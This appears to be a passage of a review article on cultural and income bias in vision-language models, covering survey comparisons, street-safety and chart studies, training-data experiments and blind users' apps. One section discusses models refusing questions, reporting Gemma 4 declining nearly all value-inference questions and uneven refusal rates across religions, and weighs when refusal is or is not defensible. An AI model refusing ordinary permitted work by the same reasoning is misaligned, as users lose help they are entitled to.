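Howard and colleagues report that poorer survey respondents endorse authority more than richer ones, while all six models attribute it more to people in richer settings. They compare the models with the survey using a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the three income groups in the same order as the survey and −1 if it reverses the order. The correlation, averaged over the three types of values, was negative for every model, from −0.33 for Molmo to −0.83 for LLaVA and Qwen3.6.

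### How much the models differ from the survey

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of differences, and the survey's differences between income groups are tiny. The poorest group's lead over the richest disappears when the scores are rounded to two decimals. The range across income groups is 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.90 between Germany (−1.31) and China (−0.41).

The gaps are so small that the order could depend on details of the scoring. For example, approval of government surveillance counts as support for authority on two similar questions but as opposition to it on a third, which looks like an error.

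The size of the difference also varies by model. Qwen2.5-VL attributed authority values twice as often in rich homes as in poor ones, while Molmo's shares hardly changed and were slightly lower in rich homes. Molmo's negative correlation therefore isn't clear evidence that it associates wealth with authority. For both Molmo and LLaVA, lists for the same person in two settings differed hardly more than repeated lists for the same picture, so these two models add little support to the claim that all six share the pattern.

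A more cautious conclusion is that several models attribute authority less often to people in poor homes, although the survey gives no reason to expect this. The survey's income groups are relative to each respondent's own country, whereas many of Dollar Street's poorest homes are in poor countries, so it is also useful to compare countries. That comparison makes these models look worse. India and Morocco both score higher on authority than Germany and the United States, so one might expect models to attribute more authority to people in homes there.

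However, the words may not measure quite what the survey does. The survey asks about confidence in the police and whether the army should rule, while a model gets an authority point for "responsibility" or "discretion". A rich person could value discretion and distrust the army. All six correlations stayed negative when the consensus of three other models replaced GPT-5.4's labels, but this only shows that the models sort the words similarly.

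### Warmth, competence and wealth

Howard and colleagues also counted words that psychologists associate with warmth (being sociable or moral) and competence (being able or assertive). In Qwen3.6's lists of ethical values, the share of warmth words fell from 71% for low-income homes to 60% for middle-income homes and 43% for high-income homes. The share of competence words rose from 24% to 29% to 31%. This fits a familiar stereotype of poor people as kind and rich people as capable but cold.

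InternVL3 showed the same pattern for ethical values, where warmth fell from 71% to 59% and competence rose from 27% to 34%. Qwen2.5-VL showed it for moral values but hardly at all for ethical ones. Molmo's figures barely changed, and Qwen3.6's political values became slightly warmer as income rose.

These percentages count each distinct word or phrase once, no matter how often a model listed it. The word list also covered only about 39% of the phrases. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

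### Middle Eastern faces

The results for income also depended on the race of the person shown. For each pair of income groups and each of the three foundations, Howard and colleagues checked whether the model ranked the two groups in the same order as the survey. Random answers would match the survey 50% of the time.

| Model | Middle Eastern people | Range for the other five groups |
|---|---|---|
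| Qwen3.6 | 11% | 48–67% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 52–85% |
| InternVL3 | 33% | 59–63% |
| LLaVA | 37% | 44–70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56% | 59–78% |
| Molmo | 70% | 63–70% |

The researchers suggest that the four models at the top attribute faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people in any kind of home. In one example that fits this, Gemma 3 attributed tradition and respect for elders to an older Middle Eastern woman in both middle- and high-income homes. But a model that ignored the home completely should agree with the survey about 50% of the time. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 3 agreed with it only 11% and 19% of the time, so they usually put the income groups in the opposite order, which a fixed stereotype can't fully explain.

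The comparison uses the same survey data for every race, so it doesn't show how Middle Eastern respondents with different incomes would answer. The contrast between faces of different races in the same homes is stronger evidence that the models treat Middle Eastern people differently. Poor image editing is an unlikely cause, because an automatic check rated the Middle Eastern composites slightly better than the others.

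A similar problem appeared in American settings, where Gemma 3 described a young White man with words such as ambition, patriotism and adventure, and a young Middle Eastern man with words such as honor, modesty and piety. Its agreement with the moral foundations questionnaire was 61% for Middle Eastern people in American settings and 81% to 94% for the other groups. Molmo and Qwen3.6 had smaller gaps.

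Part of this depends on the wording of the question. Removing the phrase about the depicted context shrank the gap between Middle Eastern people and others across all countries from 17 points to 5 for Qwen3.6 and from 9 points to 1 for Gemma 3. For income, Gemma 3 still did much worse than chance on Middle Eastern people, but InternVL3 no longer did.

Larger models were not consistently better. For InternVL3, the correlation for authority was −1.00 at 1 billion parameters, −0.67 at 8 billion, −0.50 at 14 billion and −0.67 at 38 billion. Qwen3.6 also had a stronger reversal than the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, though the two models also differ in generation.

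### The same questions without a picture

If the authority pattern came only from how models interpret pictures, it should disappear without a picture. Howard and colleagues tested this by describing the setting in words and asking the same questions. Four models gave usable answers.

| Model | Correlation with picture | Correlation without picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| LLaVA | −0.83 | −0.33 |
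| Gemma 3 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| Molmo | −0.33 | +0.46 |
| Average | −0.54 | −0.18 |

The pattern weakened on average but persisted in three of the four models, and it grew stronger in Qwen2.5-VL. At least part of it can therefore arise from language alone. The researchers describe it as mainly an association learned from text, which pictures amplify in most of the models.

The test was very small, with 918 responses across all models and settings. That total is consistent with six models answering each of three questions three times in 17 settings. If so, each model gave 27 answers about income, or nine per income group. A few unusual lists could change a model's result, so the exact correlations measured without a picture deserve little weight.

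Even a reliable difference between the two columns would not show that skewed training images caused it. The image encoder may strengthen the pattern just by distinguishing a tiled kitchen from a dirt floor, and the association between wealth and authority could come from training text. A better test would connect the same image encoder to different language models, as Ananthram and colleagues did for questions about Western and East Asian images.

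The picture mattered less for nationality than for religion or income. Gemma 3's average correlation with the moral foundations questionnaire was 0.43 with pictures of different countries and 0.57 when the prompt only named them. For religion, Qwen2.5-VL's correlation with the survey fell from 0.41 to 0.04 without the picture. A model seems to need little more than a country's name to produce a list of national values, so recognizing the country in a street photograph may be enough to trigger the same associations.

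### How safe a street looks

Street photographs contain more of the relevant evidence, since people judge safety partly by lighting, repair and the presence of others. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) asked four models to label 1,530 street pictures from 56 cities as safe or unsafe in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*. The reference ratings come from Place Pulse 2.0, a project in which online volunteers chose the safer-looking of two pictures. Software turned these choices into a score for each picture, and the researchers split the scores at the median, so about half of the pictures counted as unsafe.

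| Model | Labeled unsafe | Correlation with ratings across cities | F1, Global North | F1, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 51.0% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.66 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.71 | 73.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.70 | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 5.5% | 0.60 | 71.2 | 41.8 |

All four models broadly identified the cities that the volunteers found less safe, but they labeled far too many streets as safe. Their F1 scores for the label "safe" were 22 to 29 points lower for cities in the Global South.

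That gap could arise even if a model treats every city alike. Suppose it labels 90% of safe streets and 70% of unsafe streets as safe, wherever they are. One city has 60 safe and 40 unsafe streets, and another has 30 safe and 70 unsafe. With *TP* for safe streets labeled safe, *FP* for unsafe streets labeled safe, and *FN* for safe streets labeled unsafe:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

- First city: *TP* = 54, *FP* = 28 and *FN* = 6, so F1 = 108/142 = 76%.
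- Second city: *TP* = 27, *FP* = 49 and *FN* = 3, so F1 = 54/106 = 51%.

The difference is 25 points, about the size of the gap in the study. Place Pulse volunteers rated cities in the Global South as less safe on average, so the models' tendency to label streets safe produces more errors there. Beneduce and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gap only to weaker ability on pictures from the Global South. One could test for that by comparing how often models label streets safe in different regions when the streets have the same volunteer score.

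The volunteers also didn't live in the cities they rated, and most were from the Global North. Their ratings show how a street in Gaborone looks to people who mostly live far away. If residents feel safe on a street that the volunteers rated unsafe, a model that labels it safe may be closer to the residents' view than the reference rating is. The pictures were taken between 2007 and 2012, so many of the streets may have changed.

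The models' explanations relied on similar cues. Explanations for "safe" used words such as "residential", "well-maintained" and "greenery", and GPT-5.1's explanations for "unsafe" included "barred windows", "high walls" and "no sidewalks". Walls and barred windows are also common in prosperous districts of some cities, so what they indicate about safety may depend on the place. But a model generates these keywords to justify its answer, and the answer may have depended on other features.

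The wording of the prompt also had a large effect, and can change a verdict on the same street as much as the choice of model does. GPT-5.1 labeled 24.5% of the pictures unsafe when told to answer as a man and 46.5% when told to answer as a woman. The other models shifted in the same direction, by 4 to 17 points. With no persona, the answers were closest to those for a man. The study has no separate ratings by men and women for these pictures, so it can't show whether the shift matches women's experience or exaggerates it.

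### One chart with sixty country names

The clearest evidence of a language effect comes from charts. In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) removed the country names from 100 charts on subjects such as poverty, population and investment. They gave each chart to six models with 60 different country names, one per prompt. Since the image stayed the same, any consistent difference between countries had to come from the name.

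Two other models rated how positive each answer was, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini gave the most striking examples. It described a falling poverty rate as a sign of effective policies when the prompt named Switzerland, and the answer scored 10. When the prompt named South Sudan, it described the same chart as a sign of persistent instability, and the answer scored 2. Its answers about a falling birth rate scored 9 for the Netherlands and 3 for Chad.

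Some differences could be reasonable. Rapid population growth may strain public services more in Afghanistan than in France, so a useful answer might include that. Treating a fall in poverty as bad news is much harder to justify.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed significantly between countries in 44.5% of the 1,770 possible pairs, compared with 14.6% to 28.5% for the other models. Chance alone would produce significant differences in about 5% of pairs, because the significance threshold for each pair was 5%.

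The results are more mixed across income groups. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-NeXT described charts significantly more positively for high-income countries than for low-income ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant difference between any of the groups. With 2,000 ratings per group, a test can detect quite small differences. The dramatic examples come from cases the researchers selected because the ratings diverged.

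The prompt also required a "clearly positive or negative opinion", which may have made the models exaggerate. An ordinary user who asks for a summary might see less bias. All six models are old or small by current standards, so the results don't show how today's leading assistants would describe the charts.

Mahbub and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between countries by adding a sentence saying that the country was working very hard to improve. The share of country pairs with significant differences fell from 44.5% to 24.2% for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 28.5% to 37.2% for Claude 3 Haiku. Even when this narrows the differences, it steers the model toward optimism rather than toward describing the data accurately.

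### When a model has both images and statistics

Unlike a chart, an image of a place shows landscape and buildings that a model can interpret. *SDGBiasBench* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions where this evidence should help. Its 500,000 multiple-choice questions cover topics in the United Nations' development goals, such as access to electricity and the risk of stunted growth in children. Each question comes with a satellite image, background figures such as an index of household assets, and sometimes a street photograph.

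The researchers gave three 7-billion-parameter models different parts of this material. A model given only the question has no evidence about the place and should favor no answer, but all three did. LLaVA-1.5 nearly always chose the most optimistic answer on infrastructure and education, Qwen2.5-VL often chose the most pessimistic one on health and infrastructure, and InstructBLIP tended to choose the middle one. The models had strong default answers, but they didn't share a bias against poor places.

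When models already had the question and background figures, adding images changed accuracy only slightly and sometimes lowered it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on text and neglect the images. That is plausible, but an index of household assets may already contain much of what a satellite image shows about wealth. If so, even a model that used images well would gain little from them.

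A stronger test would show models images that contradict the background figures and check whether their answers match the images or the figures. If the answers match the figures, more balanced training images may do little to change them.

### Whether a model should answer

In the value study, an additional model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, declined to answer 98.4% of the questions about people in national settings, 90.6% in religious settings and 99.5% in economic settings. It typically replied that it could not determine a person's moral values from their appearance or apparent nationality.

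There is a strong case for a model refusing to infer someone's beliefs from a picture of their living room, because the picture doesn't show what that person believes. Matching a survey perfectly would not solve this problem. Suppose 55% of poor people and 45% of rich people trust the police. A model that labels every poor person as trusting the police and every rich person as not trusting them would rank the two groups correctly but be wrong about 45% of individuals. Howard and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which they intend for auditing models, not as a target for describing individuals.

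But refusal doesn't remove the underlying associations. In the few cases where Gemma 4 answered, it gave lists such as hospitality, honor and modesty for Morocco, and hard work, resilience and frugality for a poor home. Similar associations could still affect a caption or a story, where the model has no obvious reason to refuse.

Refusal rates can also vary between groups and with small changes in wording. InternVL3 refused 72% of questions about the political values of people in Christian churches but only 52% for people in Hindu temples. Asking the model to imagine being the person in the picture reduced its refusal rate in national settings from 27% to 2%.

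A sensible rule would be for a model to decline to guess a particular person's values but to report survey results about a group when a user asks for them, including how much the group's members disagree. The model can also help a novelist invent a character without presenting its suggestions as facts about real people.

Refusing to judge streets would be harder to defend. Surveys are expensive, and a planner may reasonably want a quick estimate of where people feel unsafe. But a city could mistake the estimate for its residents' opinion. If the model is optimistic, the city could overlook streets that need better lighting. A model corrected to match Place Pulse could label whole districts unsafe because they look unfamiliar to foreign volunteers. Beneduce and colleagues recommend checking the results against ratings by local people and using models alongside surveys, not in place of them.

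Describing a chart is an ordinary task that a model has no reason to refuse. It can report how much poverty fell without judging the country. If the user wants an opinion, the model should name the facts that make the same trend good in one country and bad in another.

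## Experiments that change the training data or the prompt

Studies of finished models can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of model design, size or training time. In a training experiment, researchers keep these the same and change only the image-text pairs. If the resulting models differ more than models trained repeatedly on the same data, the data must be the cause.

Such an experiment still doesn't show which feature of the data matters. A dataset with more pages from Malawi has different pictures, languages and kinds of website. The most informative experiments change these features separately.

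### English captions compared with the whole web

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of dropping every pair without an English caption, as the builders of many datasets do. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of one web-scraped dataset:

- an English version, with only the pairs that had English captions
- a global version, with captions in every language and very little filtering
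- a translated version, with the global version's pictures and all captions machine-translated into English

Each model was trained on 10 billion samples. Each version had three models, trained from different random starting points to measure how much results vary by chance.

Developers rarely train on raw web data, so the team repeated the comparison after a quality filter had removed about 60% of the pairs. The table shows the results of these filtered runs in percent, and the last column gives the change in the main runs. In the landmark test, a model has to name 884 landmarks in 84 countries. In the COCO test, it has to find the caption that belongs to a picture.

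| Test | English | Translated | Change | Change in the main runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 46.05 | 48.28 | +2.23 | +1.44 |
| GeoDE | 90.53 | 90.57 | +0.04 | +1.02 |
| Landmarks | 28.21 | 30.67 | +2.46 | +5.62 |
| ImageNet | 66.96 | 66.32 | −0.64 | −2.13 |
| COCO, image to text | 56.72 | 52.80 | −3.92 | −5.28 |

The filtered runs used a tenth as many pairs and apparently one model per version, so small differences mean little. The change on GeoDE, for example, is about 25 of its 61,940 pictures. But the direction is the same in both sets of runs, and all five changes in the main runs are larger than chance would explain. Landmarks gained the most in the main runs. An English-only model had mistaken Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower.

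In the main runs, the English-only models recognized 29.9% of Dollar Street pictures from homes with incomes up to $200 a month, and 62.4% of those from homes above $1,998. Training on translated global data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for Europe and North America, so part of the narrowing probably came from lower accuracy on pictures from richer homes.

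Removing the English filter therefore closed about a sixth of the income gap. Skewed data could have a much larger total effect, because the global version is skewed too, and photos of poor homes are presumably rare on the web in any language.

Translation mattered a great deal. With untranslated global data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 48.8%, compared with 48.5% for English data, a difference well within the variation between runs. The test uses English labels, so a model that has seen cooking pots only with Swahili captions may not connect them with the English word.

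Pouget and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on words. They gave a simple classifier the models' image vectors for up to 25 example pictures from each country and had it name the country of new GeoDE pictures. It was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only models, 37.1% with the global ones and 36.5% with the translated ones. The added pictures clearly changed the image encoder, whether or not the captions were translated. However, a 13-point gain in naming countries came with a gain of only one point in naming objects on the same dataset, so the country test is a poor substitute for testing what users need.

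### The loss on standard tests

Global data lowered accuracy on ImageNet and COCO, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to keep the English filter. One explanation is the Western slant of these tests. Another is that the training budget was fixed, so every Turkish or Hindi pair replaced an English one. English makes up only about 35% of the pairs in a later, larger version of Google's dataset, so a model trained on 10 billion samples with that mix would train on about 3.5 billion English pairs instead of 10 billion.

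Pouget and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both kinds of data by combining them. The table shows the accuracy of each training plan in percent. All the plans use about the same total amount of training.

| Training plan | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global data only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Global data, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
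| Equal parts of both versions throughout | 48.3 | 69.7 |
| English, then global data for the last third | 49.2 | 68.4 |

Finishing training on English data restores the ImageNet score but shrinks the landmark gain from 5.6 points to 2.1. Mixing the two versions throughout training keeps 4.5 points of the gain and lowers the ImageNet score by 0.7 points. English tuning is still attractive for a company that already has a model trained on global data, because training a mixed model from scratch costs more than 12 times as much as a short tuning run.

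The researchers also argue that later tuning on global data can't bring English-only models level with models trained on global data throughout. Their results support this only for short tuning. An English-first model that spent the last third of its training on global data came within 0.3 points of the all-global models on landmarks. These comparisons cover landmarks and ImageNet, so they don't show how much of the gain for poor homes would remain after English tuning.

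In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) added image-text pairs in other languages and lengthened training in proportion, instead of keeping a fixed budget, so that the extra languages did not displace English. A model the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP model still lost accuracy on ImageNet, but a larger model's accuracy rose from 80.5% with English data to 81.3% with worldwide data.

This suggests that training on global data doesn't have to cause the loss, at least if the developer can afford a larger model and a longer run. The *MetaCLIP 2* dataset has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them English, so the worldwide model needed more than twice as much training. A small company with a fixed budget would still face the trade-off.

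Some developers still train mostly on English data. Chuang and colleagues say that 90% of SigLIP 2's training data is in English, which may help explain why its income gap is only slightly narrower than that of earlier SigLIP models.

### One hundred billion pairs

More pairs hardly changed the income gap in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but they could still help a model learn about rare things. Suppose one web picture in a billion shows a particular festival. A dataset of 1 billion pairs has one such picture, and the model sees it a hundred times. With 100 billion pairs and the same amount of training, the model sees a hundred different pictures of the festival once each.

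The results partly fit this expectation. When the dataset grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, the large model's accuracy at naming the country where Dollar Street pictures were taken rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. In a test of matching pictures and captions, the average score rose by 2.8 points for languages that are rare on the web and by 1.3 for common ones. Scores on standard tests changed little, with ImageNet up 0.7 points and COCO image-to-text retrieval down 0.4.

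Recognition of household objects on Dollar Street improved by only 1.2 points. Adding more data with the same mix helped the models tell countries apart much more than it helped them identify objects in poor homes.

The gains also didn't clearly carry over to a vision-language model. Wang and colleagues connected the medium-sized image encoders to PaliGemma, a Google model that answers in text. Its average score across the tests was 75.1 with the encoder trained on 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. Most of these tests weren't designed to measure cultural coverage, so they could have missed an improvement in it.

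Wang and colleagues also measured how filtering affects a trained model. They compared three datasets of 5 billion pairs each: a random sample of English pairs, pairs chosen by CLIP score, and pairs chosen by their own filter model. The table shows the medium-sized model's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
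| COCO, image to text | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| GeoDE objects | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Country of GeoDE pictures | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |

Both filters badly hurt the ability to name countries, and Wang and colleagues' own filter nearly halved accuracy on landmarks. They conclude that filtered datasets do worse on cultural diversity. Most of the tests support this, but their filter raised accuracy on Dollar Street by 2.3 points.

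The results by income are also unexpected. CLIP's filter lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the poorest group and 3.4 points for the richest, narrowing the income gap from 32.7 to 30.1 points, even though CLIP gives lower scores to pictures from poor homes and so removes them disproportionately. One possible reason is that accuracy on the poorest homes was only about 33% before filtering, so it had less room to fall.

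### Giving rare languages more weight

Seven languages (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) together make up 0.8% of the 100-billion-pair dataset. Wang and colleagues raised each of them to 1% by sampling its existing pairs more often, without adding new pictures. Maori accounts for about 0.001% of the dataset, or a million pairs, so at a 1% share, a model trained on 100 billion samples would repeat each Maori pair about a thousand times.

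The benefits varied by language. For the medium-sized model, accuracy in finding the right caption for a picture rose from 28.6% to 39.8% in Filipino and from 36.3% to 38.5% in Bengali, but didn't change in Hindi. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The model got better at naming the country of GeoDE pictures (up 4.5 points) but slightly worse on Dollar Street pictures (down 1.1).

On household objects, overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The income gap narrowed from 30.4 to 27.8 points, but nearly two thirds of the narrowing came from lower accuracy in the richest homes. With the smaller datasets of 1 and 10 billion pairs, the same change in languages moved the gap by less than a point, widening it in one case and narrowing it in the other. Rebalancing languages therefore seems to improve results in those languages without reliably helping poor households.

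### Japanese pages and translated English pages

Developers can add training data in a new language by collecting web pages in that language or by translating existing English captions. Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for Japanese in *WAON*. They tuned separate copies of a small SigLIP 2 model on 155 million image-text pairs from Japanese web pages, on the Japanese part of Re-LAION, and on English Re-LAION pairs with captions translated into Japanese.

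The main test has 1,870 pictures of 374 Japanese subjects, such as the Shiba Inu dog and Tokyo Tower. The starting model recognized 87.8% of the pictures. Accuracy rose to 95.1% after training on the new Japanese collection and to 93.0% after training on the Japanese part of Re-LAION, but fell to 76.8% after training on translated captions. On ImageNet with Japanese labels, the translated data gave the biggest improvement (3.6 points).

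The three collections also differed in size and filtering, so in a further experiment the team applied the same filter to all three and drew 10 million pairs from each.

| Tuning data (10 million pairs) | SigLIP 2 | OpenAI's CLIP | Typical mentions per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 12.2 | – |
| New Japanese collection | 91.6 | 70.2 | 608 |
| Japanese part of Re-LAION | 90.6 | 65.2 | 820 |
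| Translated English pairs | 85.7 | 40.1 | 67 |

The last column gives the median number of captions that mention each subject. Translation can supply the Japanese word for "dog", but it can't add pictures of Japanese festivals to a collection that has hardly any. CLIP's gains were large because the test's labels are in Japanese and CLIP had learned mainly from English text.

These results differ from those of Pouget and colleagues, who found that translation helped, because the two experiments used different pictures. Pouget and colleagues translated captions from pages around the world into English, which kept the varied pictures. The translated Japanese data kept the pictures from English pages. In both experiments, models did better on non-Western subjects when their training pictures came from a wider or more relevant set of pages.

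Sugiura and colleagues attribute the improvement to "native web origin", which includes both the pictures and the way Japanese people describe them. Translating the Japanese captions into English and back would help separate the two. Japan is also a rich country with a large web, so the study is evidence about geographic skew but has little bearing on poor households. Collecting 10 million picture-caption pairs would be harder in a language with a thousandth as many web pages.

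### Balancing concepts

Several recent datasets balance the things that captions mention. Chuang and colleagues start with lists of words and titles from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database. They count how many captions contain each entry and set a threshold *t*. The chance of selecting an entry is then:

- 1, if fewer than *t* captions contain it
- *t* divided by the number of captions that contain it, otherwise

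An earlier English version used a threshold of 170,000 captions per entry. If 2 million captions contain "kitchen", the method keeps each one with a probability of 8.5% (170,000 / 2,000,000). It keeps every caption containing "calabash" if there are only 3,000. The team sets a separate threshold for each language, so that entries below it make up 6% of matches in every language. With one threshold for all languages, a common word in a small language could fall below it, and the method would keep all of that word's captions.

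Balancing the data by concept should help with objects that are rare in it. It does much less for common objects that look different in poor homes. If 95% of the kitchen pictures show well-equipped kitchens, about 95% still will after the method discards most of them at random. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which describes an open vision-language model, uses a related method that balances concepts but not countries or incomes. It selects 85 million image-text pairs, 65 million in English and 20 million in Chinese.

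### Training on photographs from the tests

A more direct remedy is to train on photographs of ordinary homes. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report a gain of up to 65% from training on Dollar Street, by far the largest in this field, but this probably overstates the improvement a user in another poor home would notice. The collection's labels are unusual, and the result also depends on how the data is divided. Unless researchers put all of a home's pictures in either the training set or the test set, a model can train on one corner of a kitchen and be tested on another corner of the same kitchen.

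Even a real gain for low-income homes could be due to region rather than income. According to *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, 3,503 of the 3,842 low-income pictures in its version of Dollar Street come from Africa and Asia, and none come from Europe. Extra training on low-income homes is therefore almost the same as extra training on African and Asian homes.

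Training on GeoDE reduces the problems of shared homes and odd names, but its tidy photographs may not prepare a model for a crowded, dark kitchen. The most useful check is to train on one collection and test on the other, because a model can't pass by learning the style of a single set of photographs. The gains in *GeoNet* may also come from learning the style of one source, since all the pictures came from Flickr, and the fine-tuning for NormViz may have taught the models the test's answer format.

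### Naming the country or income level

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* tested prompt changes on Dollar Street with a contrastive model that handles 201 languages. The researchers took the basic prompt "This is a photo of cutlery" and translated it into local languages, added a country ("from Cameroon"), or added a phrase about wealth ("from a poor country").

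The measure was recall, the share of a topic's correct pictures that the model ranks in its top N, where N is the number of correct pictures for that topic.

Translating the prompts from English into other languages lowered recall for pictures from lower-income homes in 35 of the 39 countries that had such pictures. Recall rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the other four (Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tanzania). Machine translation makes mistakes, and the model had probably learned less from most of these languages than from English.

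Naming the country helped in 38 of 42 countries. The table shows average recall for lower-income homes, in percent, for the main model and two others. The neutral phrases, such as "a home", contain no words about wealth.

| Model | Basic prompt | Country | "Poor" | "Rich" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-SigLIP (main model) | 30.3 | 41.6 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| Multilingual CLIP | 22.2 | 44.9 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
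| OpenAI's CLIP | 25.4 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 28.3 |

The neutral phrases serve as a control. For OpenAI's CLIP, they raised recall by 2.9 points, while the phrases about poverty raised it by 4.6, so more than half of the gain from the poverty phrases may have nothing to do with poverty. The effect of country names is too large to explain this way.

When the prompts named poor countries, the main model's recall rose by 9.7 points for the poorest households and fell by 22.5 points for the richest. The test's design partly explains this trade-off, because the ranking has a fixed number of places and a picture from Cameroon can enter only if another picture drops out.

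A better ranking also doesn't mean the model would identify a single picture correctly. Suppose a photograph of a latrine in Cameroon scores 0.20 for "toilet" and 0.22 for "shed", while a photograph of a French toilet scores 0.21 for "toilet". Adding "from Cameroon" to both prompts raises both of the latrine's scores by 0.03 and lowers the French toilet's score to 0.19. The latrine now ranks first in a search for toilets, but the model would still label it "shed", because its score for "shed" is 0.25 and its score for "toilet" is 0.23.

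The method is therefore most useful for searching. Prompts that named Burundi or Cameroon retrieved pictures of pit latrines that the basic prompt had missed, so someone building a dataset could use such prompts to find more varied pictures. They would have to know that the ordinary results are one-sided, and the prompts can't retrieve pictures that aren't in the collection. The study doesn't show whether mentioning the country would help a person who uploads a photograph of their own kitchen, and that person would also have to know to mention it.

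### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies and gives all changes in percentage points. The changes come from different models and tests, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Benefit | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global data with translated captions instead of English only | Translation and a new training run | Dollar Street +1.4, landmarks +5.6 | ImageNet −2.1, COCO −5.3 |
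| The same, ending with English | A short tuning run for an existing global model | Landmarks +2.1 | ImageNet unchanged |
| 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion | Collecting 90 billion more pairs | Dollar Street +1.2, naming its countries +5.4 | ImageNet +0.7, COCO −0.4 |
| More weight for seven languages | A new training run | Filipino captions +11.1, GeoDE countries +4.5 | Dollar Street −0.2, ImageNet −0.3 |
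| Tuning on Japanese web pages | Collecting the pages and 245 million training samples | Japanese subjects +7.3 | ImageNet in Japanese +1.5 |
| Country in the prompt | None | Recall for lower-income homes +11.3 | Large losses for richer homes |

For a company that trains its own models, dropping the English-only filter is the best-supported first step. The pictures are already on the web, the experiment used repeated runs, and a larger model can avoid the loss on ImageNet. Tuning on local web pages suits a developer who serves one country that has plenty of such pages. Changing the prompt requires no retraining, but it mainly changes which homes a search favors. The function prompts that Nwatu and colleagues tested narrowed the income gap but found fewer correct pictures overall.

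None of these remedies comes close to closing an income gap of about 30 points. The changes to web data varied languages, websites, concepts or the number of pairs, but none deliberately added pictures of poor homes. A direct test would train one model with 100,000 extra photographs from poor homes and another with the same number from richer homes in the same countries, with equally careful captions. It would then test both models on homes that neither had seen. The difference in their results would show how much the shortage of pictures from poor homes matters, separately from country and language.

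## Assistants and agents in use

Blind people use apps that describe photographs to identify a can they are holding, read a letter or find out what is printed on a shirt. They often can't check the answer by eye, so they may miss an error that would be obvious to a sighted person.

### Photographs taken by blind people

For *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (2024), Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues asked 165 people on the survey platform Prolific to find pictures related to their own cultural background in VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and sent in with questions. They kept the 324 pictures that at least two people agreed on, which were linked to 60 cultures.

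Sixty participants then judged captions for 100 of the pictures. They rated captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as accurate more than 90% of the time, while two older open models were wrong more than half the time. The two leading models could identify Japanese mochi, Korean kimchi and Indian papad, but they confused banknotes from Bahrain, Jordan and Egypt, a serious mistake for someone paying in a shop.

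These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about any one culture because each has only about five pictures. The 60 cultures are also those of the people who selected the pictures, not where blind users took them, so a jar of kimchi in VizWiz may have been in an American kitchen. A caption can also be accurate without being useful, and participants still preferred captions by people who had added cultural details.

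### An Apsara on a T-shirt

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in September and October 2023. All of them used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, which is based on GPT-4.

One participant, a native Khmer speaker, owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer in Cambodian tradition. Seeing AI described the dancer as an animal. The same participant had trouble finding any app that supports Khmer. Another tried to read a Quran with English and Arabic side by side, and the Arabic seemed to stop the app from reading the English as well. A third shopped at a Mexican store next door and spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product, then got a message that Seeing AI couldn't recognize it.

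These failures probably have different causes. More varied training pictures might have prevented the T-shirt failure. The barcode failure looks like a gap in a product database, and an app fails on Khmer text because its developer hasn't supported Khmer. All three leave the user worse served because the makers had other customers in mind, but only the T-shirt failure is clearly a matter of image training data.

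The owner of the T-shirt caught the error because they knew none of their shirts had an animal on it. Other participants shook cans to tell beans from corn, felt the fabric of a shirt, asked a sighted person or tried a second app. A second app doesn't always help. One participant photographed a room and got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another. Two apps could also agree and both be wrong, particularly if they were trained on similar web pictures.

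Checking by memory works best for a person's own belongings. It would help much less with an unfamiliar gift or a product in a foreign shop, where cultural errors are also more likely.

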